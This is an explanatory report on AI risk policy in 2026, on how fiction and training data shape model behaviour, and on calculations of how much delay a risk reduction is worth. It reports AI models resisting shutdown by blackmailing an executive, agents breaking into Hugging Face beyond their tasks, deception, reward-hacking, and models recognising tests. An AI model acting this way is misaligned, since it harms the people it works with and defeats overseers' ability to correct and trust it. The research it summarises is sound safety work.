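Two weeks after the "hoax" posts, on September 29, Trump and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. An order issued the same day told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" for all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter, so the name doesn't mean the government now expects superintelligence. On October 4 Trump announced a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In December Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

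The election may explain some of this. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026), citing the Washington Post, reported in September that Democrats were using Trump's resistance to regulation against Republicans in the midterm campaign. The Accord came five weeks before the vote, which the Democrats won. But the break-in at Hugging Face and the insiders' warnings were also recent, and several of the companies had asked for oversight, so we can't tell from the timing which of these mattered most.

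Rivalry with China pushed against regulation. Trump told Reuters in early November that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Voluntary commitments fit both statements, since they let the White House respond to the alarm without slowing AI development much.

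Officials who call a danger imaginary can still act on it. Trump's officials restricted powerful models before the "hoax" posts and extracted promises from the companies soon after.

We can't rule out that ridicule had an effect. Without it, the Accord might have been binding, or the June order might have come before Mythos. More than 16 months passed between Trump's repeal of Biden's order and the order that replaced it. Officials justified their approach in that period by citing innovation, censorship and China, but they may also have found the subject easier to ignore because it sounded silly. To show that, we would need drafts, memos or testimony in which someone dropped a proposal for that reason. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information even about its framework for testing models.

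Congress has been slower than the White House. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, its members had made three major proposals by December 4, and none had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

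The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. In 2024, a reporter described SB 1047's language about models acting on their own as "straight-out-of-science-fiction", and Wiener preferred to talk about pathogens. Two years later, legislators who want such a rule can cite a real case.

### Beijing and Brussels

Trump said that only China was happy about the "conspiracy" against AI. But in November 2026, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI builds ever better AI, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential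 risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

Qiushi's main readers are party officials, so it would be an odd place for propaganda aimed at Washington, although Beijing would benefit if it persuaded Americans to slow down. The essay has no legal force, but that same month China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. Together, the essay and the promises weaken the claim that only Americans are worried, though they don't show that China would keep to a joint slowdown.

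Euronews' *Enter the hoax buster* (2026) reports that Europe and China were both calling for guardrails when Trump dismissed the fears as a hoax. The European Union already had some under its AI Act, which has imposed duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. The accompanying code of practice includes loss of control among the risks to assess.

Yet in July 2026 the EU postponed its own AI law's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027 and August 2028. At the 2025 Paris summit, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had said both that AI "has to be safe" and that Europe had to cut red tape. The case for postponement was based on the burden of compliance, and the delayed rules cover uses of AI that are already common and very different from those in *The Terminator*.

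## Has the imagery changed what researchers, companies and AI models do?

Researchers and companies make many important decisions about AI before any government gets involved. The image of a machine uprising could influence these decisions by making safety research look silly, or by frightening people into founding a company or holding back a product. It could also influence AI models themselves, because they learn from text that includes many stories about AI turning on people.

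### A subject scientists avoided

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on AI's long-term future. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, most of them leading AI researchers. One group examined public fears about AI, which the panel's chairs thought "popular novels and movies" had fueled.

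Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that the panel doubted that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. The group suggested reassuring the public that such outcomes were unlikely, even though some members wanted research into how likely an intelligence explosion was. The panel also recommended more work on verifying how complex systems behave, which is a large part of what safety researchers now do.

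David Krueger, now an AI professor at the University of Montreal, arrived there as a master's student in 2013, already worried about extinction. In *Diary of a doomer*, Krueger recalls that nearly everyone who heard about this worry mocked it. Yoshua Bengio, one of his supervisors, put the concerns down to people reading "too much science fiction". Bengio has since become one of the best-known scientists to share those concerns. This is Krueger's own memory of an argument he feels he has won, but it fits what others wrote about the period.

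*AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) calls the attitude "Terminator-aversion" and suggests that sensational press coverage led researchers to associate all talk of AI risk with Hollywood. It also mentions a more practical motive, fear that such talk would lose the field its funding or lead to regulation. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Andrew Critch and Krueger list the association with science fiction as an obstacle to serious discussion.

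The best-known dismissal came from Andrew Ng, who had served on the AAAI panel and by 2015 was chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Mars might be overcrowded in hundreds of years, he said, but nobody could do anything productive about it yet. He repeated the comparison in March 2016, and Fortune (2016) quotes him as saying that he didn't object to committees studying the problem, "but I don't want to be on it".

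Ng's argument is about timing, and it was reasonable if dangerous AI was centuries away. A 2023 survey by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, also called *AI Risk Skepticism*, quotes Stuart Russell's reply that the world was already putting huge resources into more capable AI. Russell thought a better comparison was a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there. Ng also spoke of AI becoming conscious and turning evil, which the argument about goals doesn't require. Eden complained in 2016 that critics often did this, and that some even attributed film plots to writers who had explicitly rejected them.

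### Respectability

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers together with economists, lawyers and ethicists in Puerto Rico. The organizers kept the media out so that people could speak candidly, according to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). An open letter published that month called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". It described the potential benefits first, including an end to disease and poverty, and referred to the dangers only as "potential pitfalls".

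More than 70 people had signed the open letter by January 11, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), an announcement from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. They included Horvitz, Russell and all three founders of DeepMind, Google's AI company. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) reports that the total later passed 8,000.

The mild wording was probably a tactic. Krueger told colleagues at the time that the list of research priorities accompanying the letter lacked urgency, and guessed that this was "a deliberate move to gain wider support". The list did cover machines that resist being switched off, but as a technical problem in designing a system's goals. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and five colleagues, similarly illustrated how AI could go wrong with a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase.

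Keeping a distance from the films seems to have helped, but it doesn't explain most of the change in opinion. Bart Selman chaired the AAAI panel with Horvitz. About five years later, in a set of slides titled *Intelligence Explosion*, he recalled that the warnings had come from outside the field and had seemed "too alarmist". Many researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machines were finally starting to see and hear.

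Krueger similarly explains that alignment became ordinary engineering after 2020 because language models were hard to steer and companies needed alignment methods to make them useful. In *Diary of a doomer*, he calls the version that most researchers accepted "sanitized" because it left out extinction. He also thinks researchers discussed the danger only because publicity about Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* obliged them to defend themselves. If he is right, the sensational coverage that made the subject embarrassing also led researchers to discuss it.

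Much more money is available for AI safety work now than in 2015. That year, Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which awarded about $7 million to 37 projects that summer. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that one funder, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. Applications to MATS, a program that trains safety researchers, rose about 20-fold in three years.

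Researchers who report bad news about AI now face commercial pressure more than ridicule. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about how good AI would be had to clear "a much, much lower bar" before publication than claims about its downsides. Many safety researchers share funders, offices and friends, and Transformer also reports that critics worry this closeness will lead them to read too much into signs of "rogue" behavior, as some scientists did 50 years ago with apes that seemed to use language.

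### Building it before someone worse does

Fear of AI has also led people to build it. In June 2014 Musk told CNBC that he had invested in AI companies to keep an eye on the technology, and cited *The Terminator* as an example of what could go wrong. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he emailed Musk that nobody could stop AI development, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI with several others in December.

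Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, largely because they wanted a company that put more emphasis on safety. Jacob Coxon described a similar belief among its staff, that no rival would be as careful. Founding each company made sense to people who expected somebody to build the technology anyway, but it also added a competitor. In July 2026, OpenAI was reportedly hurrying to catch up with Anthropic when its own agents broke into Hugging Face.

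Altman wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI development, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most tasks. Altman credited Yudkowsky with getting people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind raise money and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. He may have been teasing an opponent, but the claim is plausible. *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*, an online discussion, collects other cases in which a warning may have encouraged what it warned about.

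Nobody can say by how many years these companies sped up AI development. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and Google already had an unreleased chatbot when ChatGPT appeared. Somebody would have built such systems without OpenAI, but the company probably brought forward their public release and the enormous investment that followed. Films seem to have played a minor part, since Altman's 2015 post recommended Bostrom's book, which relies on argument.

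### What restraint has cost

Companies have also held back models. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after poor results in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so customers seem to have waited only weeks longer for a new model. OpenAI wrote that month, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

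Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. Moonshot reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent, according to The Next Web. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so the new one kept about five-sixths of the improvement it would otherwise have made. In early December it still ranked first on one independent index among models that anyone can download, so the removal did little to hurt Moonshot's competitive position. The removal also did little to reduce the danger, because most of the gain in hacking ability remained and a criminal could train the downloaded model on the missing material.

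Other proposals would restrain the whole industry. In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to pace its development of AI. In January he had advised people to avoid "doomerism", by which he meant, among other things, "thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way", as quoted in *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*. The two positions are consistent, since someone can dislike apocalyptic language and still want to slow down.

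On November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

Such limits need a measure of ability, and they suggested perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model gave the first word of a two-word text a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. The geometric mean of these probabilities is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A better model has a lower perplexity, so the agreement would bar companies from going below a set perplexity without better safeguards.

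Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that relying on it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. This can make a model much better at hacking or programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text. The objection is serious because such training can also reward cheating.

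Kaplan's figures also point to a problem with existing laws. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in California's SB 53.

Each of these decisions can be explained without a film. Altman and Brockman were describing the outcome in *The Terminator* when they wrote about surrendering human control, but the companies also had reason to worry about alignment tests, a real break-in and pressure from governments.

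### How a model might learn from Skynet

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Developers then train it to behave as a helpful assistant. Pretraining teaches it what kinds of characters exist and how they behave. If most of the AIs in that text lie to their makers and resist being shut down, the model may do the same when someone tells it that it is an AI.

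Alexander Turner, who worked on the theorem about power-seeking and is now at Google DeepMind, called this self-fulfilling misalignment in his 2025 post *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, he described the idea as "pretty hypothetical" but thought the mechanism was probably real.

AI models can adopt behavior that their training data only describes. Transformer describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When they told the model it was Latent's AI, it answered in German, although it had been given no examples of Pangolin doing so. While Anthropic was training Claude 4, the model sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's own research,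 probably because it had been trained on transcripts that the researchers had published.

### Changing what models read

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of the hypothesis in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion adjustable numbers, which is small by current standards. They trained each on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and varied only the material about AI. One model got ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed the roughly 9 percent of documents that mentioned AI or described menacing nonhuman minds such as HAL 9000. The other two got ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AIs faced difficult choices and behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other).

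The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with a good and a bad option. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. Of the scenarios, 2,671 came from articles and resembled situations covered in the artificial documents. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and tested whether what the models had learned carried over to situations the documents had not covered.

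| What the model read about AI | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary web text** | 45% | 40% |
| **Almost nothing** | 31% | 22% |
| **Extra bad examples** | 51% | 40% |
| **Extra good examples** | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and it lasted. After all the models had the same further training as assistants and were told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the one trained on ordinary text. Adding good examples only near the end of pretraining gave most of the benefit. Adding them also lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

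The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. A model guessing at random between two options would choose the bad one half the time, so the 51 percent could reflect guessing rather than a tendency to behave badly. The extra bad examples made no difference on the textbook questions. After the assistant training, the model given those examples behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text, perhaps because a model that recognizes bad behavior is easier to train out of it. However, bad examples that the researchers added only late in pretraining had a lasting effect.

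The filtered model's result supports the hypothesis better, because removing text about AI lowered the rate of bad choices by 14 percentage points on the article questions and 18 on the textbook questions. But the filter removed news and research papers as well as novels, so nobody can tell how much of the effect came from fiction.

Tice and colleagues separately tested fiction about good AI by adding more than 5,000 public-domain stories rewritten to include one, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. These stories helped much less than the targeted documents. Much of the text in stories is scenery and plot, whereas the targeted documents closely resembled the test. Fiction about bad AI may therefore also have little effect on a model of this size.

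The experiment has other limits. The researchers had the resources for only one training run for each version, so some of the differences may be luck. They also measured which answers the models chose, which is not the same as how they would act. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed examples they expected to cause trouble from real training data. This usually improved models' multiple-choice answers, but they could not tell whether it helped in open conversation.

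### The blackmail test

Anthropic tested larger models in a situation where they could act. In its best-known test, a model handling a company's email reads that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in up to 96 percent of trials, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a longer technical account, considers where this behavior came from. Anthropic's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, with few cases of a model using tools such as email. The researchers think that, in an unfamiliar situation, the model took the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. They write that it "most likely" learned those expectations from science fiction.

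In a related test, Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name, which suggests that its good conduct was partly tied to the character called Claude. The researchers also had AI write new stories in which a fictional AI followed Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Training on 14 million tokens of these stories, roughly the length of 100 novels, made bad behavior noticeably less common, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Training on a larger set of stories and documents about the principles reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

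These results show that stories can improve a model's behavior, but not that other stories had made it worse, because a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. The researchers also trained a model on 3 million tokens of conversations, with no stories about AI, in which it gave careful advice to people facing ethical dilemmas. The average rate of bad behavior across three tests fell from 22 percent to about 1 percent. To test the claim about science fiction directly, Anthropic would have to train a model on data that excludes it.

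Some press coverage left out the "most likely". Silicon Canals (2026), a technology news site, published a correction in October after an earlier article presented science fiction as the proven cause. The correction also qualified Anthropic's statement that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in fewer than 1 percent of trials, and later models may have read about the test during pretraining.

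### Other explanations

Instrumental convergence might produce the same behavior in a model trained on no text about Skynet. One model justified blackmail on the grounds that "my decommissioning would end my ability" to pursue its assigned goal. Russell's coffee robot would reason the same way. But the model could have copied this reasoning from a story or from Russell. A clearer test would be whether models trained on no text about AI still resist shutdown once they are good enough at planning.

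Careless scoring during training is another possible cause. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarizes work by Anthropic researchers in which models that learned to cheat on tasks began to misbehave in other ways. The usual safety training corrected this in chat but not when the models acted as agents. Careless scoring fits the Hugging Face break-in better than science fiction does, since OpenAI found that its training had rewarded similar cheating. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat where training encourages it.

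The explanations can overlap. In the same Anthropic research, the wider misbehavior disappeared when the models first read documents saying that a model could cheat in this way without being bad. The scoring led to the cheating, but whether wider misbehavior followed depended partly on what the models had read.

Finally, researchers may find models behaving like film villains because they look for that behavior, a possibility Turner himself raises. The blackmail test gives the model a threat, a secret and little else to work with, so the resemblance to a thriller comes partly from the people who wrote the test.

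### Should people write less about AI danger?

Turner does not think novelists and safety researchers have a duty to stop writing stories about dangerous AI, even if those stories make AI more dangerous. After a reader worried that people would use the hypothesis to blame those who give warnings, he added a notice to his post asking people to "intervene on AI training, not on human conversations". He also doubted that enough people would censor themselves to make a difference.

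An experiment by Tice and colleagues supports him. They added about 5 billion tokens of bad examples, equivalent to some 40,000 novels, to a small model's pretraining, and its rate of bad choices rose by only six points, so one more novel would hardly matter. The existing stories will also remain, so future models would not get a clean collection of text even if people stopped telling such stories now.

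Companies can deal with the problem much more easily because they choose their models' training data. They can remove such stories, label them as examples of bad behavior or add better ones. Adding better stories worked best for Tice and colleagues, whose examples often showed an AI considering the bad option and rejecting it. A model trained without any examples of deception may not recognize it, and models used for safety research will need to understand how things go wrong.

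People also can't decide whether to slow AI down, or how to test it, without describing what might go wrong. If the danger comes from goals or careless scoring, a ban on gloomy stories would leave the danger in place and make it harder to discuss.

The case for keeping text out of training data is stronger for technical details than for fiction. In some evaluations, Claude Sonnet 4 recognized less than 10 percent of the time that it was being tested, while Sonnet 4.5 mentioned it more than 80 percent of the time. Redwood Research thought this was probably because Sonnet 4.5 had seen similar tests in training. Alek Westover of Redwood told Transformer that companies should filter out discussions of security measures, so that a misbehaving model would have to work out for itself how to get around them and might make mistakes that people could catch. That would mean removing research papers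 and test transcripts, but not *The Terminator*.

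## How much delay is a reduction in risk worth?

Most people would accept a year's delay to avoid a likely catastrophe, but hardly anyone would accept a century's delay to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. Between those extremes, the answer depends on a few quantities, and the short calculation below shows which matter most. Its inputs are rounded or invented, so the results are illustrations, not forecasts.

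### The break-even point

Let *p* be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone if developers go ahead now. Let *m* be the share of people who die each year anyway, and *d* the amount by which a year's delay lowers *p*.

Suppose success would bring centuries of healthy life, so that the rest of an ordinary life hardly matters by comparison. People alive today would then care only about their chance of reaching that future. If developers go ahead now, the chance is 1 − *p*. If they wait a year, a person has to survive the year, which has probability 1 − *m*, and the launch then has to go well, which has probability 1 − *p* + *d*. The two choices are equally good when

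(1 − *m*)(1 − *p* + *d*) = 1 − *p*

Because *m* is small, this means that *d* is about *m*(1 − *p*).

About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, so *m* is 0.76 percent. If *p* is 10 percent, *d* is about 0.7 percentage points. For people now alive, a year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 10 percent to less than 9.3 percent.

| Chance of catastrophe without delay | Cut that a year's delay must achieve | Cut as a share of the risk |
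|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 0.76 points | 76% |
| **10%** | 0.69 points | 7% |
| **50%** | 0.38 points | 0.8% |
| **90%** | 0.08 points | 0.1% |

The required cut in risk shrinks as the danger grows, because people who die during the wait lose a smaller chance of a good future. Delay is hard to justify when the danger is small: if the risk is 1 percent, researchers would have to remove three-quarters of it in a single year. If *p* is lower than *m*, even removing the whole risk would not be enough. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand should therefore reject the delay, however good the safety research is.

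The answer also depends on age. An 80-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 5 percent chance of dying within a year, and a 30-year-old roughly 0.1 percent. With *p* at 10 percent, the older person gains from a year's delay only if it cuts the risk by almost 5 percentage points, while the younger person gains if it cuts the risk by more than 0.09 points.

### If the benefits are modest

Many people don't expect AI to bring centuries of life. Suppose instead that it would prevent 30 million deaths a year, about half of all deaths, and that each person saved would live another 20 years. A year's delay then costs 600 million years of life. A catastrophe would cost 8.2 billion people an average of about 40 years each, or 328 billion years of life. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.18 percent, so the delay breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.18 points. (A catastrophe would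 also have cancelled the benefits, and allowing for that lowers the figure slightly, to 0.16 points when *p* is 10 percent.)

If AI would prevent only 10 million deaths a year, the break-even cut in risk is 0.06 points. If each person saved gained 40 years of life instead of 20, it is 0.37 points. If a one-year pause in AI would delay treatments by only six months, because trials are slow and factories are scarce, it is 0.09 points. Counting higher incomes and better mental health would raise the figure.

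The enormous benefits assumed in the first calculation raise the cut in risk needed to justify a year's delay only about fourfold, from 0.18 to 0.69 percentage points. Even larger benefits would not raise it further, because only the people who die during that year miss out on them, and everyone else gets them a year later.

### Do future people count?

Both calculations leave out everyone who has not been born. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many people could live if humanity spread through the nearby galaxies. Even its most conservative estimate implies that each second of delay in settling them loses more than ten trillion possible lives.

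Bostrom nevertheless concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a year's delay wastes roughly a billionth of the opportunity, while extinction wastes all of it. Lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth a hundredth of the opportunity, or 10 million years out of a billion. Bostrom therefore argued that such a reduction would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

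The conclusion depends on total utilitarianism, the view that every additional happy life makes the world better. Person-affecting views reject this and hold that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone who exists or will exist anyway. Bostrom noted in 2003 that a utilitarian with a person-affecting view would have to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe, as the break-even formula does.

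People can also give future generations some weight without letting their interests decide the whole question. If all future generations together matter as much as everyone alive today, extinction is twice as bad as it would be if only living people counted, and in the modest case the break-even cut in risk halves to 0.09 percentage points.

Even for someone who cares only about the long-term future, waiting is risky because humanity might go extinct in the meantime. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) compares this risk with the danger from superintelligence. Suppose pandemics, nuclear war and other threats together have a 0.1 percent chance of ending humanity each year, and that a superintelligence that worked as intended would remove them. The break-even formula still applies, with 0.1 percent in place of the death rate. At a *p* of 10 percent, a year's delay has to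 cut the risk from superintelligence by about 0.09 percentage points. That is a small reduction, but needing it for every year of delay rules out waiting millions of years. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be "a rational gamble for humanity".

*The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that human extinction caused by AI differs from extinction caused by an asteroid. An asteroid would leave nobody to build a civilization, but an AI might build one itself. A strict total utilitarian could not assume that the future was lost, and would have to ask whether the AI's civilization contained happy minds. This is a fair challenge to total utilitarians, but nobody knows whether such an AI would experience anything at all, and the argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who wants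 human beings to survive.

### The surgery comparison

Twenty-three years later, Bostrom (2026) took up the other half of the problem in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which considers only people now alive. The paper compares AI development to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since everyone alive today will die without some medical breakthrough. Critics of AI development have compared it to Russian roulette.

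The simplest version of the argument compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *p* is the probability that launching kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when *p* is below about 97 percent. If success would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to about 33 percent.

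These figures caused some alarm, but they are of little use in judging delay because they compare launching superintelligence only with never having it. Bostrom next assumes that developers can choose when to launch and that safety research removes a fixed percentage of the remaining risk each year. The table gives the wait that maximizes life expectancy.

| Risk at the start | Risk falls by 1% a year | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year |
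|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | No wait | No wait | 7 months |
| **20%** | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| **50%** | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| **80%** | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

The waits are longest when the initial risk is high and research moves at a moderate pace. Very slow research usually reduces risk too little to justify waiting, while very fast research soon makes further waiting unnecessary. The table follows nearly the same rule as the break-even formula. Waiting is worthwhile until the next year's reduction in risk is smaller than *m*(1 − *p*), less a small correction for people who would die even after a success.

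Bostrom then adds considerations that are more about people's preferences than about AI. One is a discount rate, which makes each year of life count for less the further off it is. Another is how much better life would be after superintelligence. A third is whether an extra decade matters less to someone who already expects to live a thousand years. The table below adds them one at a time.

| Assumptions | 20% risk, falling by 10% a year | 50% risk, falling by 1% a year |
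|---|---|---|
| **All years count equally** | 8 months | No wait |
| **Adding a 3% discount rate** | 2.6 years | 29 years |
| **Also making later life twice as good** | No wait | No wait |
| **Also making each extra year matter less** | 1.1 years | 4.4 years |

Bostrom describes the overall pattern as robust, with modest delays in most cases. That is true of many combinations, but in the right-hand column the best delay jumps from zero to 29 years and back. Nobody can determine the correct discount rate by studying AI.

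Bostrom's model also makes a short delay look more than three times as deadly as it would be. To give people 40 more years of life on average, Bostrom assumes that one person in 40, or 2.5 percent, dies each year. The real figure is 0.76 percent, because most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. With that rate in Bostrom's formula, a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year justifies waiting about 11 years instead of 8 months. The true answer is somewhat lower, because the death rate among these people will rise as they age, but it is still years rather than months.

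Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Researchers are likely to learn most about a system's safety once it exists, when they can examine it and use it to help with the work, so a pause of some months or a few years at that stage would improve safety more than an equally long pause now. In some versions of the model, it is even worth speeding up the earlier stage to reach this one sooner. The advice is sensible if developers can recognize when they have reached that stage and then stop. But a pause before launch would not prevent harm during testing, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

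### What the critics say

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström found the paper shocking from a writer who had done so much to make people take extinction seriously. Häggström objects that it leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about. He also thinks most ordinary people would refuse even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. This is a guess that a survey could test.

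Häggström's strongest objection is about consent. He argues that nobody should take such a gamble without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population, which Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss. The calculation supports this objection, because an 80-year-old needs a cut in risk about 50 times as large as a 30-year-old does before a delay is worthwhile, and averaging hides that conflict. Bostrom does discuss the conflict between age groups. He argues that giving extra weight to people who are old, ill or poor favors an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and less time to wait, though this assumes that the treatments would reach them.

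Readers of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* raised further problems. One reran the model assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20 percent risk falling by 10 percent a year, the optimal wait grew from 8 months to 11 years, and people could still expect to live about 1,000 years. The one-tenth figure is assumed rather than justified, but the calculation shows that the case for haste weakens quickly once people care even moderately about future generations.

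Readers disagreed about how much people care about future generations. One cited falling birth rates and a study by Stefan Schubert and colleagues in which most participants, when simply asked about extinction, did not consider it uniquely bad. Another pointed out that governments plan to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their current citizens and leave future ones with large debts. This evidence is consistent with people giving the future some weight, but much less than a total utilitarian would.

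Other readers asked about ways to live longer without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that these would matter a great deal. He writes that if people became confident that aging would slow by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to launch in 50 years, when the risk would be minimal. Specialized medical AI, which a ban on superintelligence would still allow, could therefore strengthen the case for the ban by making the wait less deadly. But the paper doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is.

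Bostrom replied in the same discussion that he does not hold the paper's narrow view all things considered, and regards it as one voice in a "moral parliament". The paper leaves future generations for later work, in a passage Häggström calls "a kind of deniability clause". It also states that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Philosophers routinely work out what a single moral view implies, but the surgery comparison is much easier to remember than the paper's caveats.

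### Wealth and the value of staying alive

AI might also make people rich, and an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has plenty. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) examines how this affects how much risk is worth taking. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies growth, told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that AI could be more important than electricity but also "more dangerous than nuclear weapons".

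In Jones's simplest model, a society can run a powerful AI for as long as it likes. Each year the AI runs, consumption grows by 10 percent and there is a 1 percent chance that everyone dies. When the society switches the AI off, it keeps the wealth it has gained, and both the growth and the danger end.

Each further year brings 10 percent more consumption at a 1 percent risk of losing everything. The society should continue until a year of life is worth ten times a person's annual consumption. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. Spread over 40 years, that is $250,000 a year, roughly six times what the average American consumes, so it makes sense to start. As people become richer, further consumption adds less to their lives, but they would still lose everything by dying, so the ratio rises from six toward ten.

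How long the society runs the AI depends on the curvature of utility, meaning how fast extra consumption loses its value. Economists often use logarithmic utility, in which every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. With this function, the society runs the AI for 40 years, consumption grows about 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction is 33 percent. With a more sharply curved function that economists also use (a curvature of 2 instead of 1), the society stops after four and a half years, about 57 percent richer, and the total risk is 4.4 percent. If the annual risk of extinction is 2 percent instead of 1, the society never starts the AI with either function.

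The acceptable risk is therefore one in three under one ordinary assumption about the value of money and one in 23 under another. People who disagree about AI may really disagree about how much better off they would be with 50 times as much to spend.

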